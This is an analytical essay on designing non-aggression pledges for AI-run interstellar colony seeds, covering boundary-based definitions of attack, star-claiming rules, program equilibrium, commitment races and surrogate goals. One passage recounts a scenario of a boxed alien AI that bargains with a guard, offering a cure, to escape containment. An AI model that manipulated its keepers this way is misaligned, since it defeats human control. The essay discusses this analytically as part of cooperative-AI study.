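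The UN's 1974 definition of aggression leaves its list of acts open. The Security Council may decide that other acts are aggression too, or that a listed act is not grave enough to count. A colony would wait years or millennia for a ruling from such a council, so an open list would let it decide for itself what counts as an attack. A closed list would prevent this, but would allow any attack the drafters forgot to include.

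### Boundaries and consent

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, offers the more abstract idea of a boundary, a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall and a national border. Critch thinks boundaries matter in bargaining because they give each side a safe fallback if talks fail.

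A later part of the series, *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, makes this formal. Critch divides the world into an environment *E*, the system's interior *V*, and a boundary with two parts. The passive part *P* takes in influences from outside, as sensors do. The active part *A* acts on the world, as engines and transmitters do. Infiltration is then

*I*(*V*<sub>t+1</sub>, *A*<sub>t+1</sub> ; *E*<sub>t</sub> | *V*<sub>t</sub>, *A*<sub>t</sub>, *P*<sub>t</sub>),

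where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another. Suppose you already know everything about a habitat, including what its sensors register. Infiltration is how much better you could predict its interior and its next actions if you also knew the state of the outside world. If the crew learn about the world only through their instruments, infiltration is zero. A projectile that tears through the hull raises it. Statisticians call a layer that screens off inside from outside in this way a Markov blanket.

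Crossing a boundary does not always violate it. Critch describes two single-celled paramecia that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each opens through its own decision process, so neither has wronged the other. His norm for civilizations in *Acausal normalcy* would require a civilization to get consent before visiting another's region or sending memes, artifacts or copies of itself there.

*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* discusses a proposal by the researcher known as davidad to build into AI systems a rule against crossing boundaries. Such a rule would protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, which develops inside the body. This limit is useful for a pledge because failing to rescue a neighbour then does not count as attacking it.

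The mathematics of boundaries is not ready for a seed to use. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski, an AI researcher, says he would like a mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary" but sees no framework that provides one. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* also found little convincing mathematics behind the idea. For now, the mathematics can guide a drafter's wording but cannot replace that wording.

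### Eight hard cases

The table shows whether each definition would count an act as an attack.

| Act | By damage | By boundary | By consent | UN list of 1974 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Destroying an inhabited structure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entering a claimed system unarmed | No | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Taking an unused star inside another's claim | No | Depends on the claim | Depends on the claim | Only if armed forces take it |
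| Dismantling a planet with simple life | If microbes count | Yes, every cell has a boundary | Yes, microbes cannot agree | No, it protects only states |
| Sending malicious code | Once it does harm | Possibly not | Yes | Not named |
| Running a dangerous physics experiment | If it goes wrong | If it goes wrong | Yes | Not named |
| Making a threat and not carrying it out | No | No | Yes | Left out |
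| Destroying a projectile in flight | No, nobody is aboard | No | Yes, its owner objects | No, the launch came first |

A ban based on damage would take effect too late to stop the experiment, and it would let a colony occupy a neighbour's system as long as nothing breaks. A ban based on consent alone is too broad, because it would count shooting down an incoming weapon as an attack and let a hostile neighbour object to anything, even a telescope pointed its way. Consent works better as a condition on crossing boundaries, which is how Critch uses it, but several cases still need their own rules.

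**Entering a claimed system.** A seed may learn that its target is occupied only after launch. The seeds in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan carry fuel only for braking, so such a seed must either stop there or drift through space forever. The UN's rule on outstaying consent suggests a compromise in which the seed could stop at the system's edge, take what it needs to launch again, and leave by a date the occupants set. Until it brakes, the seed looks just like a relativistic kill vehicle, so it should follow a course that would miss every inhabited body.

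**Simple life.** Michaud notes that space agencies already try not to contaminate other worlds. He suggests that a probe should not land on a planet suspected of having life, or enter its atmosphere. A seed would lose little by following this rule, since one airless planet the size of Mercury supplies enough material for a full swarm of collectors. But he also warns that sensors might miss unfamiliar life, and a seed that could use the planet's material has little incentive to search carefully. The pledge should therefore require seeds to presume life until a thorough search finds none.

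Malicious code arrives through the receiver, the part of the boundary meant to let the outside in, so Critch's measure might show no infiltration while a virus takes over the colony. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) distinguishes harm done by a message's meaning from harm done by its code. A short text announcing that the Sun will explode tomorrow could cause panic, true or not. If recipients can print a message and study it on paper, it can do harm only through its meaning. A long technical message needs a computer, and even the program that decompresses it is the sender's code.

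Hippke and Learned imagine a message from space that contains an alien AI. Its recipients run the AI in a sealed box on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI could still bargain with its keepers, perhaps by offering a guard a cure for his dying daughter. If its chance of escape were one in a thousand each year, it would have a 50% chance of escaping within about 700 years. Hippke and Learned conclude that nobody can decontaminate a complex message with certainty, but they think the risk is very small and would read the message anyway.

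Their advice to senders is more useful for a pledge. They would send no code, only plain text, pictures and music in formats that need no advanced computer. A seed can check a message's format far more easily than it can predict the message's effects. Sister colonies could still exchange software when the receiver asks for it.

**Experiments.** Some physicists worry that a violent enough experiment could trigger vacuum decay, a change in empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A one-in-a-billion chance of destroying a billion inhabited systems does as much expected damage as destroying one for certain. Nobody could ask all the inhabitants for consent, and some would not have evolved yet. Defenders of particle colliders argued that cosmic rays have collided at higher energies for billions of years without causing a disaster. That argument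 suggests a workable limit for a colony, which could run no experiment more violent than events that often happen in nature.

Wilmshurst notes that the UN's 1974 Definition of Aggression leaves out threats, although the UN Charter forbids them. A pledge should ban them. If rivals trust a colony to keep its pledge, its threats to attack can only be bluffs, and making them would lead rivals to doubt the pledge. The ban should not cover a colony's warnings that it will defend itself.

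**A strike against an attack that has not landed.** Stopping a projectile in flight injures nobody, but hitting the launcher can. If a neighbour 10 light years away launches at 90% of light speed, a laser beam fired back as soon as the defender sees the launch will arrive almost nine years after the projectile hits. The beam can prevent later launches but not that one, so a drafter should treat it as retaliation, subject to whatever the pledge says about retaliation.

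### Rules for claiming stars

Whether taking an unused star is an attack depends on who owns it. If claims can last indefinitely, a bad rule for deciding ownership could matter for billions of years.

Under a rule of first arrival, a star belongs to whoever reaches it first. The rule is simple for one system but easy to abuse on a larger scale, because a colony could claim a galaxy by scattering tiny probes through it.

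Under a rule of actual use, a colony would keep only what it uses. The rule needs a threshold for what counts as use, because industry grows slowly at first. At the doubling time in Freitas's design, a 443-ton payload would take about 3,200 years to reach the mass of Mercury. A rival that arrived after 500 years could truthfully say that almost everything in the system was unused. A colony that wanted to save a star for later or leave a planet wild would also lose its claim to it.

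A third option is a border halfway between the two sides' origins, so that each side takes the empty stars nearer to its own origin. Both sides can work this out from a star map without exchanging messages. Two colonies launched from Earth share an origin, so they would have to measure from the first stars they settled. The rule also favours the slower side. A colony that spreads twice as fast as its neighbour would settle two thirds of the line between them if stars went to whoever arrived first, but only half under this rule.

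Light lag causes another difficulty, because one side may expand past the midpoint between their homes before it could know that it had a neighbour. If the homes are 1,000 light years apart and one side spreads at half the speed of light, this happens when the other starts more than 500 years later. If both start at the same time, each sees the other before its own frontier reaches the midpoint, because light outruns the frontier.

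Combining these rules avoids the worst problems. Each side keeps any system it occupied before it could have known of the other, and the halfway border divides the stars that are still empty. First arrival then matters only when two seeds reach the same star.

### When "who came first" has no answer

Suppose seed A lands on its star, and seed B lands two years later on a star 10 light years away, by clocks at rest relative to both stars. According to special relativity, an observer moving along the line from A's star towards B's, at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, finds that the time between the landings is

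(2 − 10*v*) / √(1 − *v*²) years.

A negative result means that B landed first.

| Observer's speed | Time between landings | Who landed first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 years | A |
| 10% of light speed | 1 year | A |
| 20% | 0 | Neither |
| 50% | 3.5 years | B |
| 90% | 16 years | B |

These observers are all correct. A third seed flying from A's star to B's at half the speed of light could accurately record that B came first.

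Observers can disagree about which of two landings came first if the gap between them in years is smaller than the distance in light years. If the gap is larger, light from the first landing reaches the second site before the second landing, and everyone agrees on the order. Light crosses a planetary system 100 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun in 14 hours, so the order of landings a day apart there is certain. In a galaxy 100,000 light years wide, the order of landings tens of thousands of years apart can be in dispute. A rule that gives the first arrival only its own system therefore rarely leads to such disputes, but one that adds every star within 20 light years could let two colonizers each claim the other's home system.

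The UN General Assembly treats the first use of armed force as evidence of aggression, but this test can fail between distant colonies. If two colonies 10 light years apart launch weapons within ten years of each other, neither can see the other's launch before its own, and which launch came first depends on the observer's motion. A pledge should let a colony respond only to a launch it has already seen, because all observers agree that such a launch came before the response.

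A shared reference frame would settle the remaining disputes. One option is the frame of the cosmic background radiation, a faint glow left over from the hot early universe that reaches every star from all directions. The radiation looks slightly warmer ahead of a moving observer, so anyone can work out which clocks are at rest relative to it and date landings by them. Colonies from Earth might prefer the Sun's frame. The Sun moves at about 370 kilometres per second relative to the radiation, so the two frames can disagree by up to four and a half days for stars 10 light years apart, and by about 120 years for opposite sides of the galaxy. Neighbours' pledges therefore have to name the same frame.

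Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* explains how strangers might agree without talking. Two people who must meet in Paris but can't communicate will probably both choose the Eiffel Tower at noon, especially if each knows the other is also trying to guess where to meet. Critch mentions space exploration, where signals take a long time to arrive, as a possible use. The rest frame of the cosmic background radiation is the most obvious reference frame for aliens to choose, but they may not be looking for one, and might divide the stars by some other rule. The makers of colonies from Earth don't need to guess, because they can write the same frame into every seed before launch.

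### A sample clause and two ways around it

> This colony shall not do any of the following to other living or thinking beings without their prior consent, or build, arm or assist anyone else to do so: (1) damage or disable what they live in or depend on, or launch anything on a course that would do so; (2) enter a star system they occupy, except that a craft already in flight may stop at its edge to refuel and must then leave; (3) settle an empty star nearer to their home star than to its own, once it knows of them; (4) send them code, or any message they cannot read without a computer; or (5) threaten any of these acts. It shall treat every planet and moon as inhabited until it has searched for life there and found none. It shall run no experiment more violent than events that often happen in nature. It may deflect or destroy a weapon in flight.

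*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* expresses doubt that any finite set of rules could guarantee safety, and a seed that interprets its rules literally would find gaps in this definition of an attack.

A seed could push the border toward its neighbour by moving its own home. Suppose the two home stars are 40 light years apart, so the border lies 20 light years from each. The seed settles a star beside the border and declares it home, which moves the border to 10 light years from the neighbour. Repeating this moves it to 5 light years, then 2.5, which is less than the distance from the Sun to its nearest star. The seed has attacked nobody and entered no occupied system, yet the neighbour has almost no room left to expand in the seed's direction. Landlocked countries raised a similar worry about the UN's 1974 definition of aggression, and wanted its ban on blockades to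 cover denying them access to the sea. Fixing each side's home as the star it held when the two first became visible to each other would prevent a seed from moving the border this way.

The clause allows plain text and pictures, so a much more capable colony might also persuade its neighbours to let it take their planet apart. They would have consented, much as Hippke and Learned's guard might consent to free the AI. *Pseudo-Ethics of a Bracewell Lurker* considers that a civilization might later decide it had been unfit to judge such an offer. It proposes that the probe assess the other side's competence before making contact, but here the colony that wants the planet would be making the assessment. Requiring consent that the neighbours would still endorse afterwards comes closer to what the makers want, but the colony could not check for that endorsement until the planet was gone.

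## Choosing the form of the pledge and avoiding a race to commit first

The sample clause lets a colony shoot down a weapon in flight, but it does not specify what the colony may do to whoever launched it. It also binds the colony towards everyone, even neighbours that have pledged nothing. Makers could choose differently on both points. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unconditional commitments from those that depend on events or on what others do. For a seed, a conditional pledge can take three forms.

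### Four forms of pledge

| Form | What the colony does | Who can exploit it | What it must know about the other side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional | Never attacks, even in reply | Any hostile neighbour that learns of it | Nothing |
| Reciprocal | Treats each neighbour as that neighbour last treated it | A neighbour that can destroy it in one blow, or that cares little about the distant future | What the neighbour last did |
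| Peaceful with punishment | Never strikes first, but imposes a fixed penalty on attackers and then returns to peace | An attacker that hides its identity or frames somebody else | Who launched the attack |
| Conditional on the other side's program | Spares only those whose programs would spare it | A rival that displays a false program | The program the rival is really running |

An unconditional pledge cannot cause a mistaken attack, because no sensor reading can trigger one. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), such a commitment can benefit whoever makes it when it removes a threat that kept others from cooperating. The pledge helps with a frightened neighbour but encourages a hostile one to attack.

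Reciprocal and punishing pledges both commit a colony to respond to an attack. A reciprocal colony treats others as they treat it, while a punishing colony imposes a penalty whose size its makers set before launch. The punishing colony can impose this penalty on behalf of a victim that no longer exists.

### Programs that read each other

The pledge that depends on the other side's program comes from a branch of game theory called program games. Suppose two colonies each choose once between attacking and holding back, with these payoffs (the colony's own comes first):

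| | Neighbour holds back | Neighbour attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colony holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Colony attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the neighbour does, attacking earns 1 more. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, though both would prefer 3.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's text before acting. If both submit "if the other program is identical to this one, hold back; otherwise attack", each gets 3. A player that submits anything else triggers an attack and gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing its program alone, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

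Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can enforce any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. Some of these outcomes are lopsided, so programs that read each other's code can reach a peace that is unfair to one of them. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld said that one program could always cooperate while the other cooperated only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first gets 1.8 and the second 3.4. The first still has no reason to change, because any change would leave it with 1.

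Matching text is also brittle. An extra space breaks the match, and so does rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, attack; otherwise hold back", which means the same thing. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to the other program's behaviour. With a small probability ε, it holds back unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and does the same.

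If ε were zero, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If ε is 1%, the chain is 99 simulations deep on average before one holds back, and every program above it copies that choice. A neighbour that always attacks gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 3ε. When ε is 1%, that average is 1.03, compared with 3 for peace. Attacking stays unprofitable as long as ε is below two thirds.

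Other researchers have written programs that hold back only if they can prove that the other side will. Two such programs hold back from attacking each other, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic, which says that if a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Here P is the statement that both hold back. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the simulating and proving programs also keep peace with one another, but none of them keeps peace with a program that spares only exact copies of itself.

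The simulating program leaves alone a neighbour that has unconditionally pledged never to fight. PrudentBot, one of the proving programs, attacks such a neighbour, because it attacks any neighbour unless it can prove that the neighbour would very probably fight back against a constant attacker.

Oesterheld gave Filan a reason not to exploit pacifists. The other side's makers may have chosen at random among several programs, some of which cooperate only with those who spare pacifists. An encounter with a pacifist might then be a simulation that one of those conditional cooperators is running to see how its rival treats pacifists. This deters an attacker only if it thinks its opponent's makers may have chosen a program this way.

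### Why strangers can seldom play

A colony would first have to obtain the stranger's program and a convincing signal that the stranger is really running it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* warns that revealing source code may be impractical and that the resulting commitments may be incompatible.

The colony would then have to understand the program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible. Simulating the program avoids that problem, but it means running an alien mind on the colony's own computers, which is the danger Hippke and Learned describe. If the rival were 1,000 light years away, the simulated version would also be 1,000 years out of date and could not have consulted any newer version of the colony.

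Contests between programs that read each other's code have gone badly on Earth, even without these obstacles. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which analysing code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Oesterheld remembers another, from about 2014, in which programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway. Language models may be better at analysing code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that they wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it, but those programs were given their opponents' code.

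A third party makes it harder to know whom to punish. In one of Cooper and colleagues' games, player 1 has to punish whichever of two others defects first. If it simulates one of them at random and sees it defect, it cannot tell whether that player defected first or is punishing the other. Programs that share a source of random numbers can solve this problem. A colony watching two neighbours fight may have the same problem if it missed a small, dark first strike and saw only the reply.

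Colonies from the same home have the best chance of playing a program game because they can carry the same program text and know what it means, at least until one of them rewrites itself.

### Punishment that arrives late

A colony that cannot read its rival's program can still threaten to retaliate against an attack. If the retaliator is *D* light years from the attacker, responds as soon as it sees the launch and sends weapons at half the speed of light, the punishment arrives 3*D* years after the launch. An attacker that discounts the future at a yearly rate *r* weights a loss *t* years away by e<sup>−*rt*</sup>.

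| Distance | Delay | Weight at 0.01% a year | Weight at 0.1% | Weight at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 light years | 30 years | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |
| 100 light years | 300 years | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 1,000 light years | 3,000 years | 74% | 5% | Almost nothing |
| 3,300 light years | 10,000 years | 37% | 0.005% | Almost nothing |

If an attacker discounts the future at 0.1% a year, a punishment 10,000 years away would have to be about 22,000 times as large as the gain from attacking to deter it. An attacker can't lose more than everything it has, so no punishment that distant would deter it from seizing a prize worth more than about 1/22,000 of what it has.

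An attacker that does not discount the future gives the punishment full weight, and an AI could easily be this patient. But if it cares only about its own survival and faces a 0.1% chance each year of being destroyed by something else, it has only a 0.005% chance of lasting long enough to be punished, so it acts as if it discounted the future at 0.1% a year. A patient attacker also gives full weight to the 10,000 years it holds the prize before the punishment arrives.

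In the payoff table, attacking a peaceful neighbour gains 1, and being attacked in return while holding back loses 3. Reciprocity therefore deters an attack only if the later loss, after discounting, still counts for at least a third of its full value. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, retaliation can be delayed by at most about 1,100 years, so reciprocity can deter only neighbours within about 370 light years.

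### False alarms and forgiveness

Suppose a colony's sensors wrongly report an attack in 1% of centuries, while a real attack comes in 0.1% of them. Then only one alarm in eleven is real. Suppose also that two colonies with such sensors both keep the pledge but follow a grim trigger, meaning that they answer a single offence with permanent war. They have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 years, which would start a war that neither wanted.

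Reciprocity does a little better, but one mistaken strike can set off repeated retaliation. If two reciprocal colonies are 10 light years apart and their weapons travel at half the speed of light, a mistaken strike by one lands 20 years later, and the other then retaliates. The first colony retaliates in turn, and a strike lands on one side or the other every 20 years until one colony forgives or is destroyed.

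Forgiving some offences stops the echo. With the payoffs above, a patient attacker expects to lose more than it gains if the victim retaliates against more than one attack in three, so the victim can forgive up to two thirds of attacks. The same limit applies to ε in Oesterheld's program, which works like a repeated game played inside the computer. Discounting at 0.1% a year over a 300-year delay lowers the limit to 55%. Real attacks also vary in size, and Oesterheld told Filan that game theorists have no settled answer to how hard one should punish a player who cooperates 95% of the time.

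Retaliation between stars is not as urgent as it was for Cold War missile crews. It cannot stop a projectile already in flight, so a colony whose weapons would survive the attack can spend years checking who launched it, with almost no loss of deterrence. A pledge to punish attackers should require that check, cap the penalty, set a date when the penalty ends, and state that a penalty within the cap does not count as an attack. Without that last provision, two colonies with such pledges would keep retaliating against each other, just as colonies with reciprocal pledges do.

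### The race to commit first

All four forms bind a colony before it knows what its neighbours have committed to. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this can be an advantage as well as a danger. He uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash.

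In Kokotajlo's argument, agents that choose purely by consequences threaten anyone likely to give in, and give in to threats that look certain. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms to the rest. A commitment counts as first if the other side learns of it before making its own, regardless of when it was made. Each side is therefore tempted to bind itself before learning what the other has done, or even thinking carefully about it.

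Two early commitments can then conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose colonies A and B must divide 100 stars, A can use only 50, B can use all of them, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, which gives each colony 50. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A about 33 and B about 67, two thirds of each side's maximum. If A has committed to the Nash solution and B to Kalai–Smorodinsky, they demand about 117 stars in total and go to war, each believing that it is resisting a bully.

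Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make foolish commitments, because the pressure to be early makes them commit when they know least. Threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people, but people can't bind themselves for life by altering their own code.

A more promising reply is to make greedy demands unprofitable without always fighting over them. If A thinks 50 is fair and B demands 67, A can accept just under 75% of the time. B's expected gain is then slightly below 50, so it would have done better to ask for 50. But if B has already committed to demanding 67, its demand won't change, and about a quarter of such meetings end in war.

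Seeds are very vulnerable to these collisions because their makers fix the rules before launch. Committing first may not even give them an advantage. If two colonies 1,000 light years apart bind themselves less than 1,000 years apart, neither can know of the other's commitment when it makes its own. But rival groups on Earth can watch each other's preparations, so each has a reason to announce its claims to nearby stars before the others do.

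Two pledges not to attack can still lead to conflict if their other terms are incompatible. Suppose two civilizations, A and B, have home stars 40 light years apart. A's pledge sets the border halfway between them and penalizes anyone who crosses it, while B's gives every empty star to whoever arrives first. B settles a star 25 light years from its own home and 15 from A's. A imposes its penalty, and B treats that as an unprovoked attack, even though both have kept their pledges.

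### Proposed remedies

Makers could commit only to principles, for example by fixing the ban on attacks and telling the colony to divide empty stars fairly. This avoids binding it to a border that nobody else recognizes. But both bargaining solutions in the example above could be called fair, so the colonies could still disagree. A neighbour that has committed to a share can also easily exploit a colony that has not.

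Another remedy is to leave room for revision. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider an agent that binds itself and later becomes aware of a possibility it had never conceived of, such as an unforeseen kind of rival. The agent works out what it would have believed at the start had it known of the possibility, and reconsiders its commitment on that basis. In the online discussion, a reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that the agent gives up no expected value, since it does what it would have chosen at the outset had it been aware of everything it is aware of now.

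A rival could exploit this by choosing which possibilities to bring to the colony's attention. The ban itself has to stay fixed, so makers could allow revisions only to the clauses on borders and penalties, and only if they make the colony less likely to use force.

With a waiting period, each side would announce its commitment, wait, and then confirm or withdraw it in light of what the others announced. The wait must last at least long enough for a message and its reply, which is 2,000 years for neighbours 1,000 light years apart. Nobody can make strangers wait, and a side that binds itself immediately gains an advantage over those still waiting. The delay is tolerable for claims to distant stars but would be dangerous for the ban on aggression, because colonies are most vulnerable in their first centuries.

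Makers might also leave bargaining to the colony, expecting a superintelligence to find a way to avoid wasteful conflict. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* disputes that this will happen by default. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites discouraging early evidence from much weaker systems, a 2026 comparison in which language models that reasoned better were quicker to defect in games played only once. However intelligent the colony is, it also can't know which rule a stranger 1,000 light years away fixed last century. Whatever the makers leave open, the colony may still meet a demand incompatible with its own. Safe Pareto improvements, changes to how a game is played that leave no player worse off, are meant to limit the damage when that happens.

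## Redirecting threats with surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

A pledge not to attack does not stop others from threatening the colony that keeps it. A neighbour could demand ten of the colony's stars and threaten to destroy an inhabited habitat if the colony refuses. If the pledge forbids retaliation, the neighbour risks little by trying. Even if the pledge allows retaliation, the colony can punish the neighbour only after people have died.

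The colony may hand over the stars, or it may refuse and the neighbour may carry out its threat. An attack is worse for both sides, because people die and the neighbour uses up a weapon without gaining a star. It happens when the two misjudge each other, for instance because each committed to its position before it could learn of the other's. Surrogate goals are a proposed way to make this outcome harmless. They are goals added to an agent to draw threats away from what it really values, and frustrating them does no real harm.

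### Threatening a decoy

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named the idea a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann (2017) imagines Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob could threaten to kill her unless she pays. So she changes her own goals to care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If Bob knows this, he can threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

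A seed's makers could do the same with decoys. For each habitat, the colony would build an empty hull that has the same size and engines and changes course just as often. The colony's AI would respond to a threat against a decoy as it would to a threat against a habitat with a million people aboard. If the colony gives in to 70% of demands for ten stars, and the neighbour carries out 80% of its threats when the colony refuses, then the neighbour carries out 24% of its threats overall.

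| What happens | Chance | Without decoys | With decoys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The colony gives in | 70% | It loses ten stars | It loses ten stars |
| It refuses and the neighbour attacks | 24% | A million people die | An empty hull breaks up |
| It refuses and the neighbour backs down | 6% | Nothing | Nothing |

The colony loses an average of seven stars per threat with or without the surrogate goal, but the goal reduces the expected number of deaths from 240,000 to zero. The neighbour has no reason to object, since it expects the same seven stars and uses the same weapon. Baumann accepts that a surrogate goal doesn't prevent extortion or stop a malicious agent from using the proceeds to grow stronger.

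He also suggests a bolder version, in which the surrogate goal is to prevent something actually good, so that carrying out the threat would benefit its target. He thinks this version would be particularly brittle.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, define it for players who hand their decisions to representatives, much as makers hand theirs to a seed. If Π(*G*) is the outcome the representatives would reach in game *G*, and **u** lists the original players' payoffs, then a new game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if

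**u**(Π(*G*′)) ≥ **u**(Π(*G*))

for every player with certainty. An improvement on average is not enough.

Their main example has two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert with an army or to yield it and keep the army at home. If both demand it, they fight a devastating war. The governments trust their commissions but can't predict them, so they agree to new instructions. Each commission may send only its leader, without an army, and must treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. In the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

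| What the commissions choose | Before: payoffs with armies | After: payoffs the commissions pursue | After: payoffs the countries get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If each demands the desert a quarter of the time, war breaks out in one case in sixteen, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If each demands it half the time, the average rises from 0 to 1. Both countries gain in either case, so the governments don't need to know how often the commissions will demand the desert.

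This reasoning depends on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an option that does worse than another no matter what the other side does, and removing such options does not affect their play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is harder to accept for a colony. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that context can influence people's choices even when payoffs are identical, and an AI that knows a hull is empty has context that the payoffs leave out.

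They also prove that programs that read each other can sustain any safe Pareto improvement, under much the same condition as in Tennenholtz's theorem. Each side's program accepts the new game if the other's program is analogous, and otherwise sends the army. Finding an improvement is NP-complete in general, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly as games grow. It becomes easy if the representatives can play with meaningless tokens and the players decide beforehand which real outcome each combination of tokens will produce.

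A safe improvement can't correct an outcome in which one side wins at the other's expense. When only Aliceland demands the desert, Bobbesia still gets nothing, because any change in Bobbesia's favour would leave Aliceland worse off. Likewise, a weak colony that used to give way would still do so.

### Renegotiating after a clash

Some games have several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. Aliceland, for example, would prefer one in which it peacefully annexes the desert whenever both leaders demand the land. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player could accept whichever improvement the other side asks for, since in bargaining games like this one the best improvements all avoid war.

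DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution that requires less compliance, using programs that renegotiate. Each program has a default way to play and first works out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults. If the result is wasteful, each program names a set of outcomes that would be better for both, and they choose from the outcomes that appear in both sets. If the sets don't overlap, the defaults stand. For instance, two sides about to fight over territory might draw lots for it instead, with each side's chance equal to its chance of winning the war.

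Players might refuse to renegotiate for fear of weakening their position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player does at least as well with some renegotiating program as without one, if the player is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Under a similar assumption, each player can also be sure of getting at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.

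The guarantee can be unequal. In the previous section, colonies A and B went to war over 100 stars, of which A could use only 50. B is guaranteed 50 stars, because every efficient division gives A no more than it can use. A is guaranteed none, because giving every star to B is also efficient. Still, neither colony ends up worse off than it would be with no stars and no war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each program can read the other exactly, which most strangers could not do. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that can be checked without reading a player's program, because anyone watching the game can see when a player breaks them. One is disarmament, a promise not to use certain options. A neighbour could watch for a forbidden launch through a telescope, but would see it only after the weapon had left.

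Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let players commit to side payments as well. In their version of Chicken, a collision costs each driver 9 points, and the most either can get by default is 5. Under the joint commitment, a payoff of *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, so a collision costs each driver only 2 and nobody does worse. If one driver dares and the other swerves, the loser makes a larger concession that gives the winner 8, and the winner pays back 3, so the payoffs are 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. In randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements much more common. But the players have to bind themselves jointly beforehand. Colonies from one home could do this before launch, but strangers could not.

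### Building a surrogate goal into a seed

The makers should settle on the surrogate goal and publish it before launch. If a colony adopted decoys in year 500, a neighbour 1,000 light years away could not know until year 1500, and any threats the neighbour had committed to by then would target real habitats. Baumann adds that an agent that already cares about its surrogate has a reason to hide this, since revealing it invites threats. Makers who announce the decoys while still designing the seed don't yet have that motive.

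The colony must then treat threats to decoys almost exactly like threats to people. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) point out that a colony that cares equally about both gives a threatener no reason to prefer the decoy, so the threatener might still target the habitat. They suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against what it really values. But if a threatener ignores the decoys anyway, the colony will refuse more often and more people will die. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda instead proposes making the agent's successor care slightly more about the surrogate. This seems the better choice for a seed because it leaves the successor's response to real threats unchanged.

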